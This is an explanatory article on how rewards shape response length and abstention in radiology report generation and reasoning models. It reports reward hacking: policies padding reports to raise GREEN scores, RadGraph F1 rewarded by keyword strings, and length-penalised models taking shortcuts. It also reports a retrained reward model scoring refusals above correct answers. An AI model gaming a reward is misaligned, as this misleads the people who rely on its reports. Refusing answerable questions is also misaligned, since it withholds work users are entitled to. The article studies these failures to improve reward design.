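In the GREEN pairs, preferred reports averaged 56.3 words and rejected ones 52.7. Training greatly amplified this small difference. The team tried several settings for each method and first kept those with the highest GREEN scores on a separate set of cases. With these settings, DPO raised the average length of CheXagent's reports from 55.8 words to 140.2, while the radiologists' own reports averaged 58.4. Most of the extra text repeated statements already in the report.

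Hein and colleagues therefore defined a length-controlled version of GREEN:

length-controlled GREEN = GREEN / max(relative length, 1)

The relative length is the number of words in the model's report divided by the number in the radiologist's report on the same case. Suppose the radiologist wrote 60 words. A 60-word draft with a GREEN score of 0.5 keeps its 0.5. A 120-word draft with a GREEN score of 0.6 has a relative length of 2, so its score falls to 0.3 and it ranks below the 60-word draft. A 40-word draft with a score of 0.5 also stays at 0.5, because the formula has no bonus for being shorter than the radiologist's report. The length allowed without a penalty grows with the radiologist's report, so a patient with many findings can have a long report without a penalty.

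The team used this score only to choose settings. To save computing time, they did not relabel the pairs, so training still favoured the reports that plain GREEN had scored higher. The table gives the average number of words per report.

| Training method | Settings chosen by GREEN | Settings chosen by length-controlled GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| DPO | 140.2 | 68.7 |
| DPO with length term | 111.5 | 53.5 |
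| IPO | 100.2 | 58.0 |
| KTO | 71.3 | 55.9 |
| ORPO | 63.1 | 63.1 |

The DPO search varied only β, across three values, so the choice of β explains the whole difference between 140.2 and 68.7 words. Adding a length term to the loss didn't remove the need for a good selection score, because the weaker of the two length terms tried scored better on plain GREEN even though it still let reports double in length.

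### A check on a different measure

Training on GREEN pairs raised GREEN scores by about 30 per cent, but this is weak evidence of better reports because GREEN had also labelled the pairs. Hein and colleagues therefore used CheXbert, a program that reads a report and records which of 14 labels apply, such as pneumonia, fracture or no finding. Comparing the draft's labels with those of the radiologist's report gives an F1 score, which is high only if the draft includes most of the radiologist's findings and adds few others. They averaged four versions of this score, two over all 14 labels and two over a subset of five.

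CheXagent scored 47.9 before preference training. The best model trained on pairs from GREEN, a clinical metric, scored 51.7, and the best trained on pairs from BERTScore, a general text metric, scored 54.6. Both used KTO. With BERTScore pairs, even the weakest of the five methods scored 53.0, higher than any method scored with GREEN pairs.

Hein and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that training over-optimised GREEN, whose scores tended to rise with the length of CheXagent's reports, unlike BERTScore's. But excess length can't be the whole explanation, since the KTO model trained on GREEN pairs wrote reports of 55.9 words, almost the same length as before training. The pairs may also have differed in quality. In the BERTScore pairs, the preferred reports had a CheXbert score of 68.0 over all 14 labels and the rejected ones 48.8. In the GREEN pairs, the scores were 66.8 and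 50.6. By CheXbert's standard, the BERTScore pairs therefore separated good reports from bad ones slightly better. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by checking at several stages of training whether CheXbert scores peak and then fall, as gold scores did in the gold-model experiments.

The effect was weaker in CheXagent-2, a newer 3-billion-parameter model that also receives the reason for the examination. It scored 55.1 before preference training, 56.4 after DPO with GREEN pairs and 55.0 with BERTScore pairs, which reverses the order of the two metrics. Its reports grew from 46.8 words to 60.9 when the team chose settings by GREEN, and to 54.7 with the length-controlled score. The added length may be acceptable, because the model's reports were shorter than the radiologists' before preference training and grew closer to them in length.

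Training on BERTScore pairs left CheXagent-2's average score nearly unchanged, but its F1 score for pneumonia, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.284 to 0.066. Scores for other findings, such as an enlarged heart, improved. With GREEN pairs, the pneumonia score rose to 0.325. A hospital that looked only at the average could install a model that had almost stopped reporting pneumonia correctly.

### What clinicians thought of the reports

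A board-certified radiologist reviewed 18 reports in the CheXalign study, six for each of three cases the researchers picked, and marked correct and incorrect statements. In the first case, CheXagent-2 had missed small pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) on both sides and wrongly described the rest of the lungs as clear. After training on GREEN pairs, it made neither mistake. In the second case, the same trained model stated twice that there was no pneumothorax and twice that there was no pleural effusion, so some repetition remained even with length-controlled settings.

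Both models did better with GREEN pairs in the radiologist's review, whereas CheXagent had scored higher on CheXbert with BERTScore pairs. Three cases are too few to tell which result is right. The radiologist also marked statements that compared the X-ray with an earlier one, such as calling the heart "stable", when the model had seen no earlier image. Radiologists' reports contain many such comparisons, so a model can learn the phrase and even score well for it without any basis for the claim. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is incomplete without a larger study in which radiologists read the reports.

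Later studies include more clinician ratings but are still small. *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (Samokhin, Shirokikh et al., 2025) makes preference pairs with even less work. The preferred report is the radiologist's own, and the rejected one is a randomly chosen report on another patient. Any report can be preferred in one pair and rejected in another, so on average the pairs don't favour longer reports. A radiologist with 15 years' experience compared 100 reports from a model trained this way with those from the original model, judging clinical quality and completeness. The radiologist preferred the trained model in 33 cases and the original in 7, and called the other 60 ties.

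That is a clear majority of the decided cases, but one published example shows why completeness is a risky criterion. Samokhin and colleagues present it as a report with more clinical detail. The trained model's report has about 80 words, compared with about 50 in the original model's. It describes a large right pleural effusion and then a small to moderate one on the same side, but the radiologist's reference report mentions no effusion.

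Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, used reinforcement learning with a reward made of automated metrics instead of preference pairs. Six physicians then compared the system's reports on 10 images with radiologists' reports, without knowing which was which. They rated conciseness separately from correctness and completeness, and judged the two sets about equal on all of these. The overall vote slightly favoured the system. With only 10 images, the comparison could easily have missed a rare but dangerous error.

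Researchers can also use clinicians' ratings to choose the metric that labels the pairs. *CRIMSON* (2026) introduces a metric based on a language model and a test set of 100 cases, each with two candidate reports. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every candidate from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (equivalent to the reference). The new metric matched their preferences better than earlier metrics, and nearly as well as the radiologists matched one another. The candidates included randomly selected reports and reports edited by a language model, but none came from a policy trained to raise the metric. As with corrected reward models, good results on fixed answers don't guarantee that the metric will remain reliable in training.

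### Rewards that make reports too short

The reward can also change report length in the opposite direction. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO and compared several metrics as rewards. RadGraph F1 measures how closely a report's medical terms and the relations between them match those in the reference. RadCliQ combines this with BERTScore and a comparison of CheXbert labels. CheXbert scores here cover all 14 labels.

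| Reward | Mean characters per report | CheXbert | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 207 | 49.0 | 29.1 |
| RadGraph F1 | 93 | 34.1 | 23.5 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 57.0 | 32.7 |
| BERTScore | 206 | 56.5 | 33.1 |

Training on RadGraph F1 shortened reports by more than half and raised RadGraph F1 slightly, but made the reports worse on every other measure. Training on RadCliQ made reports more accurate and 17 per cent shorter. The rise in GREEN is better evidence of this improvement than the CheXbert score, because CheXbert forms part of RadCliQ, while GREEN was not part of the reward and tends to favour long reports.

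RadGraph F1 may fail differently in other training runs. According to *REVA-PO* (2026), a policy can raise this reward by writing reports that string together common medical terms but make little sense. The metric mainly detects terms and their relations, so it does little to discourage keyword lists or reports containing only a few safe statements.

*DobicVLM* (2026) adds an explicit length term to a GRPO reward. A report between 80 and 450 units long gets the full score for length, and the score falls gradually outside that range. At 550 units, it is e^(−1), or 0.37. Since length counts for only 5 per cent of the total reward, the excess lowers the total by 0.03 points. Another 30 per cent depends on how many terms from an anatomical checklist appear in the report, whether or not the statements about them are true. A policy could therefore gain more by naming extra structures than it loses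 by writing too much.

All these rewards fix the importance of each quality in advance. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization*, train a single model on many different weightings of text similarity and clinical accuracy, so that a user can set the weights when requesting a report. Users can still only weight what the automated metrics measure.

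### Findings missing from the reference reports

Every method above treats the radiologist's report as the correct answer. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, tested this assumption by having two radiologists re-examine X-rays from another public collection. The original reports did not mention an enlarged heart in 14 of the 32 cases where at least one radiologist saw one. They also omitted 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and 16 of 142 pleural effusions. Counting findings that only one radiologist saw may overstate these rates, but omissions are also normal practice, since a doctor who orders an X-ray to check the position of a tube may not need to hear about a mildly enlarged heart.

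A metric such as GREEN could mark down a draft for correctly mentioning the enlarged heart when the reference doesn't. Preference training would then teach the model to leave the finding out, and a CheXbert score based on the same references would count the omission as correct. Length-controlled GREEN could make this worse by penalising the words that describe the finding.

Kobayashi and colleagues avoid ranking whole reports against the reference. A language model edits one of the policy's reports into two versions, one that mentions a given finding and one that doesn't, and the researchers discard pairs in which editing changed the length too much. Which version is better depends on whether the patient has the finding. If the original report mentions it, the first version wins. If not, the answer is unknown, and the method corrects for this with an estimate of α, the share of all patients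 who have the finding:

loss = α × (loss for mentioning, reported cases) + (loss for omitting, all cases) − α × (loss for omitting, reported cases)

Suppose 30 of 100 patients have an enlarged heart but the reports mention only 17. A model trained with ordinary DPO would learn to omit the finding in the other 83 cases, including 13 where the patient has it. The formula's middle term treats omission as correct for all 100 patients. The last term subtracts the contribution of the 30 who have the finding, estimated from the 17 reported cases, and the first term adds a preference for mentioning the finding in those 30.

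As the researchers deleted findings from more of the positive reports, up to 30 per cent, ordinary DPO detected fewer true cases, while the corrected version still detected 76 to 77 per cent. The correction assumes that reported cases resemble unreported ones. This was false for enlarged hearts, and on real reports the correction recovered no more of them than ordinary DPO did. It recovered more omitted findings overall on 500 X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, but Kobayashi and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to establish a consistent improvement.

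### Reading time and generation time

The 84 words that DPO added to CheXagent's average report come to roughly 130 tokens, assuming one and a half tokens per word. They take 2.5 seconds to generate at 50 tokens a second and 21 seconds to read at 6 tokens a second. The generation time may not matter, since a hospital can have the draft ready before the radiologist opens the image. But the radiologist still has to read the extra words and check each statement against the X-ray. Hein and colleagues counted words and didn't time any readers, so the actual time this adds is unknown. A radiologist may skim a repeated sentence in a moment but need much longer to notice that a finding is missing.

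Some systems generate much more text than the radiologist reads. In Baba and colleagues' system, three models describe the left, right and central parts of the chest, and a fourth combines their drafts into the final report. In one example, the drafts describe the left lung as "relatively clear" and the right lung as "clear", and the final report describes both lungs as clear. Combining the descriptions saves the reader a sentence but drops the qualifier "relatively".

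Gundersen and colleagues tested whether having the model write out its reasoning before the report helps. After GRPO, the reasoning model scored 56.3 on CheXbert, compared with 57.0 for the model that wrote the report directly. Generating the extra tokens took more compute without making the reports more accurate.

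## Reasoning models trained to prefer the shortest correct answer

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can take minutes to respond, while summaries and X-ray reports take a few seconds to generate. These models became common after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Developers trained many of them with a reward for a correct final answer, which doesn't reward them for stopping once they find it. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reported that such models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional models to add 2 and 3. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens, although it had reached the right answer after 39 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, generating all 901 takes 18 seconds, and generating the first 39 takes 0.8 seconds.

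### Where the extra tokens go

Chen and colleagues studied two open reasoning models, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, on three sets of mathematics problems. They divided each response into solutions, which are stretches of text that each contain an explicit answer. Most responses had two to four. In more than 92 per cent of the responses that contained the right answer, the first solution was correct, and it generally took up less than 60 per cent of the response's tokens. The second solution often repeated the method of the first.

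Both models also wrote more solutions for easier problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from school competitions, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions at the two easiest levels and 3.0 at the two hardest.

Some of the extra solutions are useful, though. In up to 8 per cent of the responses that contained the right answer, the first solution was wrong and a later one was right. QwQ got 93 per cent of MATH500 right, so stopping after the first solution could have lowered its score by as much as 7 points. Training has to remove unproductive checks without removing those that catch errors, even though the model can't predict which checks will catch one.

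### Pairs built from a model's own samples

To build preference pairs, Chen and colleagues sampled 10 responses from QwQ to each problem in a training set with known answers and discarded the wrong ones. The shortest remaining response (1,051 tokens on average) became the preferred answer and the longest (2,259 tokens) the rejected one. They also tried using QwQ's default response, generated by always picking the most probable next token, as the rejected answer. This worked less well, possibly because the default response differed less from the preferred answer.

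Even the shortest responses contained 2.5 solutions on average, so the team tried three ways of shortening them. The first keeps only the text up to the first correct solution. The second also keeps the second correct solution, so that the model continues to check its answers. The third keeps later solutions only if they use a new method.

In an invented example, the model writes four responses to one problem:

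| Response | Tokens | Final answer | First correct solution ends at | Second correct solution ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | wrong | – | – |
| B | 900 | right | 600 | 750 |
| C | 1,600 | right | 450 | 1,100 |
| D | 3,000 | right | 1,000 | 1,900 |

Response A is the shortest, but the researchers would discard it because it is wrong. If they don't shorten the responses, the preferred answer is all of B. If they keep only the first correct solution, the preferred answer is the first 450 tokens of C. If they also keep the second, the preferred answer is the first 750 tokens of B. The rejected answer is D in all three cases.

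The table gives the results on MATH500. SimPO is a variant of DPO that scores an answer by its average log probability per token and needs no reference model. RPO adds a term to the DPO loss that keeps the preferred answer probable.

| Training method | Preferred answer | Mean tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,408 | 93.0% |
| Imitation only | Shortest response | 2,360 | 93.2% |
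| DPO | Shortest response | 1,930 | 94.0% |
| RPO | Shortest response | 2,016 | 91.6% |
| SimPO | Shortest response | 1,872 | 92.4% |
| SimPO | First correct solution | 1,016 | 91.0% |
| SimPO | First two correct solutions | 1,331 | 92.8% |
| SimPO | Solutions with different methods | 1,286 | 91.8% |

Training the model to imitate short responses barely shortened its own, so the contrast with a long response seems to matter. Cutting the responses saved far more tokens than choosing among them. The accuracy figures are too close to rank the rules, because one percentage point is five problems. Keeping the first two solutions instead of only the first led to nine more correct answers but added 315 tokens per response.

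Chen and colleagues chose the rule that keeps two correct solutions and tested it on four more benchmarks: school word problems in ASDIV and GSM8K, difficult science questions in GPQA, and the AIME 2024 competition.

| Benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 742 | 382 | 49% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| GSM8K | 773 | 417 | 46% | 94.8% | 96.0% |
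| MATH500 | 2,408 | 1,331 | 45% | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| GPQA | 3,228 | 2,086 | 35% | 59.6% | 59.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 9,481 | 5,155 | 46% | 46.7% | 43.3% |

At 50 tokens a second, the average AIME response takes 103 seconds instead of 190. The 3.4-point accuracy loss on AIME 2024 amounts to one problem, although it looks the most serious, because the test has only 30 problems. That is too few to tell whether the model got worse at hard problems, and a substantial loss is still possible.

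The researchers discarded all the wrong responses, so the shorter answer wins in every pair, which gives some reason for concern. Preferring B to A in the example would add a pair in which the shorter answer loses, and the model has already written both responses. Chen and colleagues did not test such pairs.

### Length rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use the wrong answers too. The simplest reward gives a correct answer 1 minus a small amount per token and a wrong answer 0. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, instead compare each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

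λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response gets λ added to its correctness reward, whether λ is positive or negative. A wrong response gets λ only when λ is negative, so it can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a reward by Arora and Zanette that compares a response only with the correct responses to the same question:

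reward = correct × (1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation))

Here "correct" is 1 or 0 and σ is the logistic function, so the penalty is between 0 and α. If α is at most 1, a correct answer of any length gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

The user can also set the length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a token budget in the prompt and train the model to be correct and to keep to the budget. They have one reward for hitting the budget exactly and another for staying within it:

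exact: reward = correct − α × |budget − length|

maximum: reward = correct × (α × (budget − length) + δ), limited to between 0 and 1

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning (2026)* penalizes a response only if it is longer than the median length of correct responses to the same question. The penalty is λ × (length − median) / median. The method puts most of this penalty on the reasoning steps that raised the probability of the correct answer least, so the model should learn to drop those steps first.

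The table applies these rewards to the four responses above. It uses a full-strength Kimi bonus, α = 0.5 for Arora and Zanette's reward, a budget of 1,000 tokens with α = 0.0003 and δ = 0.5 for L1, and λ = 0.4 for the median rule.

| Response | Kimi k1.5 | Arora and Zanette | L1, exact | L1, maximum | Median rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (400, wrong) | 0 | 0 | −0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| B (900, right) | 1.31 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 1 |
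| C (1,600, right) | 1.04 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 1 |
| D (3,000, right) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.65 |

Response A never earns the highest reward, but D's reward depends on the rule. Under L1's maximum rule, D earns no more than a wrong answer, which makes sense if a late answer is useless. Under the exact rule, a correct answer more than 3,333 tokens from the budget would earn less than a wrong answer that matched it exactly. The median rule gives B and C the same reward, so it only discourages unusually long responses.

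Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way. They report that changing the budget in the prompt moves the model smoothly between short reasoning and longer, more accurate reasoning, and that at one setting it matches the model they started from. An operator whose deadlines vary can therefore use the same model for urgent and less urgent requests. But someone has to choose the budget before knowing how hard the question is.

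*LEASH* (2026) adjusts the penalty during training to meet a target length, much like the budget method of Liu and colleagues. It shortened reasoning by an average of 60 per cent across mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks, with what the paper calls competitive performance. Responses can also become shorter without an explicit length term. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, found this when they rewarded only correctness in models that do part of their reasoning internally before each token.

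### Stopping too early on hard problems

A per-token penalty can train a policy to give up accuracy for shorter responses. Suppose a policy answers a hard question correctly 50 per cent of the time using 5,000 tokens, or 70 per cent of the time using 10,000. If a correct answer earns 1 point minus 0.05 per 1,000 tokens and a wrong answer earns 0, a correct short response earns 0.75 and a correct long one 0.5. The average rewards are 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so training favours the short attempt and loses 20 correct answers in every 100.

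A wrong answer gets the same score here whether the model stops after 5,000 tokens or 10,000. On an easy question that takes 500 tokens, the per-token penalty subtracts only 0.025 points, so it does little to remove the needless checks that were the original problem.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) calls this a mismatch between penalty and difficulty, and reports that simply combining a length penalty with a correctness reward often makes models perform worse. It also identifies a problem in how group methods such as GRPO compare responses. Wrong answers carry no length penalty, so they lower their group's average penalty. When most responses to a hard question are wrong, a correct one can therefore lose reward for nearly its whole length, not just for being longer than other correct responses.

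Comparing lengths within each question helps, but only if the penalty is moderate. If the policy samples both lengths equally often in the example, Arora and Zanette's reward favours the long attempt up to an α of about 0.54 and the short one above that. The experiments in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* use α values up to 1. With the same equal sampling, the median rule favours the long attempt at any penalty strength, because most correct responses are long and so neither length exceeds the median.

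Results from trained models fit this account but are not conclusive. Liu and colleagues' length budget barely changed average accuracy but lowered the AIME 2024 score by about 4 points. Kimi Team and colleagues report 96.2 per cent on MATH500 for their long-reasoning model and 94.6 per cent for their short-reasoning one. On AIME the scores are 77.5 and 60.8, a difference of almost 17 points. They used several methods to shorten the second model's reasoning, so the length reward alone may not account for the difference.

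The LessWrong post *side effects of length penalty in rl* reports that small models trained with GRPO and a length penalty became more inclined to take shortcuts. The post describes these side effects as not very worrying. The training also made the models more likely to acknowledge in their written reasoning that they had used a hint in the question, and this improvement grew as token use fell.

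Length is also a poor sign of whether a model has thought enough. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) tested QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on difficult mathematics and found that they often abandoned promising lines of reasoning too soon. They switched approach more often in wrong responses, which made those responses longer. A length penalty could discourage the switching, or it could make the model abandon a good approach sooner. Developers can't tell which has happened from the token count, so they need to measure accuracy on hard questions separately.

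*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) combines the two requirements in one score. It penalizes unnecessary thinking on simple questions and measures accuracy on hard ones. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two results, 2ab / (a + b), which is low if either result is low. Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 92.8 on the simple questions and 8.8 on the hard ones. This gives it an overall score of 16.1, compared with an ordinary average of 50.8.

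### No credit for speed below a quality floor

All the rewards above except L1's exact rule give a wrong answer no credit for being short. This is a simple form of gating, in which brevity counts only once an answer is good enough. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes gates that work on whole batches. Short-RL can turn off the length penalty when accuracy in a batch drops, and ASRR applies it only after the model reaches a target accuracy.

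Gating is most useful when quality comes in degrees and a bad answer can look fast, as in live captioning. In *Look Less, Hear Better*, Zheng (2026) trained a speech recogniser that transcribes people as they talk. A word's delay is the time between the end of the spoken word and its appearance as text. Zheng can measure this delay only for words the recogniser gets right, because an omitted word never appears, so a recogniser that wrote only the easy words would seem very fast.

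The reward for each attempt at a recording is:

reward = (1 − word error rate) − λ × gate × relative delay

The relative delay runs from 0 for the fastest attempt in the group to 1 for the slowest. The gate is 1 if the attempt gets at least a set share of the words right. Otherwise the gate is 0, and the attempt gains nothing by being faster.

However, a gate of 0 removes the delay penalty, so the formula treats an attempt below the floor as if it were the fastest. Suppose the slowest attempt has an error rate of 6 per cent, and another attempt, which falls below the floor, has an error rate of 45 per cent. With λ = 0.5, the accurate attempt earns 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44 and the inaccurate one earns 0.55. With λ = 0.01, the value that Zheng chose, the rewards are 0.93 and 0.55, so the accurate attempt earns more. A developer who needs a larger λ could give every attempt below the floor the full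 delay penalty.

Zheng fine-tuned the recogniser on transcripts, then trained it with GRPO. The table gives the error rate and median delay for three limits on how much further audio the model may process before it outputs a word.

| Setting | Original model | After fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 12.67%, 0.77 s | 10.91%, 0.75 s | 8.76%, 0.74 s |
| 480 ms | 8.31%, 1.17 s | 8.24%, 1.15 s | 7.84%, 1.04 s |
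| 960 ms | 7.77%, 1.65 s | 7.75%, 1.63 s | 7.66%, 1.53 s |

GRPO improved both measures at every setting, although the model was trained with it only at 480 milliseconds. The model had learned from transcripts with fixed timings to wait even when it could already recognise a word, so its delay could be reduced without losing accuracy. The comparison doesn't include GRPO without a delay term, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy gain comes from rewarding accuracy alone.

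### When there is no checker

None of these methods models human preferences. Chen and colleagues use preference training, but they derive their labels from known answers and a token count. The length rewards for reasoning also rely on known answers, and Zheng relies on reference transcripts. These references make it safe to push quite hard for brevity, because a short wrong answer can't pass as a correct one. However, the checker evaluates only the result, so it can't detect whether an explanation left out something the reader needed.

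*Correct, Concise and Complete* depends even more on a checker. It fine-tunes a model on the shortest correct responses, then penalises the tokens after the first correct answer. A developer needs known answers to tell where the penalty should begin.

For most requests, a developer can score answers only with a learned reward model. Its scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt, so the minimum acceptable score has to be set relative to the best answer to that prompt. The developer could sample several answers, keep those within 0.2 points of the best, and prefer the shortest of these. This should lose little quality, because under the Bradley-Terry model raters would choose the best-scoring answer over one 0.2 points lower only 55 per cent of the time.

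Of the ambulance dispatcher's two answers, this rule would keep the 180-token one, because the 60-token one scores 0.8 points lower. If part of that lead is length bias, the floor excludes good short answers, so the developer should correct the reward model before using it as a gate. It would also help to add a partial checker, such as a program that compares the hospital's name with a current list of burns units and gives no credit for brevity if the name is wrong. The length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues added to a learned reward had no such gate, and their model became less accurate.

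### When delay changes the outcome

A token count is only a stand-in for the cost of waiting. In some tasks that cost is part of the result, because the situation changes while the model generates its answer. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, define the reward for such tasks as:

reward = sum over decisions of R(action, situation when the action takes effect)

The model chooses the action from what it saw earlier, so a good decision can become a bad one by the time it takes effect.

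Kang and colleagues built two benchmarks. In the trading simulation, models receive the same market data, and whichever responds faster gets a better price. This advantage shrinks linearly as response time increases. In the other, models play the fighting game *Street Fighter* against one another. Kang and colleagues varied speed by changing the model's size and the precision of its weights, not by training. Their method, FPX, stores most of a model's layers at 8 bits and the layers that best tolerate lower precision at 4 bits.

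| Model in the trading test | Response time | Daily yield |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 16 bits | 1,302 ms | 17.20% |
| 14 billion, 8 bits | 801 ms | 23.14% |
| 14 billion, 20% of layers at 4 bits | 713 ms | 26.52% |
| 14 billion, 40% of layers at 4 bits | 623 ms | 12.93% |
| 7 billion, 16 bits | 619 ms | −3.28% |
| 7 billion, 8 bits | 394 ms | −12.94% |

The large model earned more as it became faster, until its decisions got worse. The small model was quicker but lost money, and lost more when it ran faster. In *Street Fighter*, the best model had 3 billion parameters and responded in about 200 milliseconds. A 1.5-billion-parameter model responded in 142 milliseconds but did worse. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so responding in under 200 milliseconds brings no advantage.

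The exact optimum is uncertain in both tests. The trading data cover two shares on one day, and Kang and colleagues report the best setting for each model on the same data they used to find it. In the game, the win rates at neighbouring settings were 77.5 and 80 per cent, a difference of one match in 40.

These tasks still show how to set a penalty for slowness. A constant penalty per second fits the trading simulation, where each millisecond of delay does about the same harm. In the game, it would keep rewarding shorter answers after speed had stopped mattering, so a penalty that begins at 200 milliseconds would fit better. A code editor has a different kind of limit, because a suggestion loses its value once the programmer has typed past it.

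Tests that ignore how long a model takes to decide can also favor the wrong model. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, used a simulator in which a model directs a robot to save objects from fire, flood or wind. Such simulators usually pause while the model thinks. They instead moved the simulation forward by the time each decision took, and measured the share of the objects' value that the robot saved.

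| Model | Fire, clock stopped | Fire, clock running | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 2.5 s |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 4.0 s |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.10 | 13.1 s |

Accounting for the delay reversed the ranking of the three models. If annotators or a reward model had compared the models' plans without seeing the delay, the preference data would probably have favoured the plans that saved least.

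Shortening the slow model's answers would help, but Zheng and colleagues avoided most of the wait another way. In their system, a language model plans several steps ahead and the robot starts on them immediately, while another model checks in the background whether the plan still makes sense. Averaged over the three hazards, the system saved 44% of the value when thinking time counted, compared with 25% for the best single language model. Most of the thinking happened while the robot was already moving, so it waited an average of 0.38 seconds per decision.

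## Rewarding a model for declining when it is unsure

Most rewards for reasoning models give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a policy loses nothing by guessing. For an ambulance dispatcher, a wrong guess can be worse than no answer, because it may send a burn patient to a hospital that can't treat burns. A developer can train a model to decline in such cases by giving wrong answers a lower reward than refusals.

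### How sure the model should be before it answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p − c(1 − p) on average. Answering therefore pays when

p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 50 per cent for c = 1, 75 per cent for c = 3 and 90 per cent for c = 9. If naming the wrong hospital does nine times as much harm as naming the right one does good, the model should name a hospital only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. Its expected error rate is then below 10 per cent, because it answers only when it is above the threshold. If half its answers are 92 per cent likely to be right and the other half 99 per cent, the expected error rate is 4.5 per cent.

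Scoring answers only as right or wrong sets c, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 0, which makes every guess worthwhile. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A guessed birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average a guess earns slightly more than 0 points when c = 0 and loses 0.99 points when c = 1.

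Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because developers optimise them for tests that reward it. Of ten well-known benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers simply right or wrong and gave no credit for declining. They propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions, so that one model could learn to adapt to any threshold. (One of their examples pairs a 75 per cent threshold with a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

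The newsletter writer russabbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, rejected this explanation outright. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that the idea isn't new, but the claim that changes to training and evaluation could fix the problem is. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that three outcomes are too few, because errors differ in size and a model can also hedge or ask a question. They also consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harm, which varies between applications. This is less of an obstacle for a developer with one task, who can estimate the harm. The harder problem is that a penalty encourages the model to decline but doesn't help it identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

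### What ordinary preference data leave out

Raters often can't check an answer, and a fluent, confident one looks more useful than a refusal. In *Rejection Improves Reliability*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on a reward model trained on public comparisons of helpfulness. They tested it on GSM8K school mathematics problems that their policy, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, had failed on every attempt. The reward model scored a refusal above a wrong answer only 27.3 per cent of the time.

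More ratings of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Public preference data usually combine answers from many models, but whether a model should decline depends on what that model can answer. Raters also have few refusals to choose from when a model rarely declines.

Xu and colleagues therefore built the pairs automatically from the policy's own answers. They sampled several answers to each question and, for arithmetic, checked them with a calculator. For GSM8K, they counted how many samples agreed instead of using the known answers in training. They assumed that a model gives the same answer repeatedly when it can answer the question correctly.

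| Sampled answers | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All right | Right answer | Refusal |
| Some right | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| None right | Refusal | Wrong answer |
| Unchecked, more than half agree | Answer | Refusal |
| Unchecked, fewer than half agree | Refusal | Answer |

When none of the policy's samples was a refusal, the researchers took one from a list of 50 written by ChatGPT. Agreement among samples is an imperfect substitute for checking the answer, because a model that makes the same mistake every time looks as though it knows the answer. The pairs also leave out c, since they rank a right answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer without specifying how much worse an error is. A developer who needs a 90 per cent threshold could change the rule so that a refusal is preferred whenever fewer than nine samples in ten are right.

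The reward model learned first from ordinary helpfulness comparisons and then from these pairs. The table shows how often it chose correctly before and after the second stage.

| Policy's record on the question | Right choice | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Answer over refusal | 73.9% → 88.4% | 95.0% → 70.6% |
| Sometimes right | Right answer over wrong | 55.5% → 76.4% | 73.0% → 69.1% |
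| Never right | Refusal over wrong answer | 49.9% → 84.7% | 27.3% → 64.9% |

On arithmetic, where the training pairs had been checked with the calculator, the reward model improved in every row. On GSM8K, it learned to score refusals higher, but it also came to score a refusal above a right answer on 29 per cent of the questions that the policy always got right.

### Fewer errors and some lost answers

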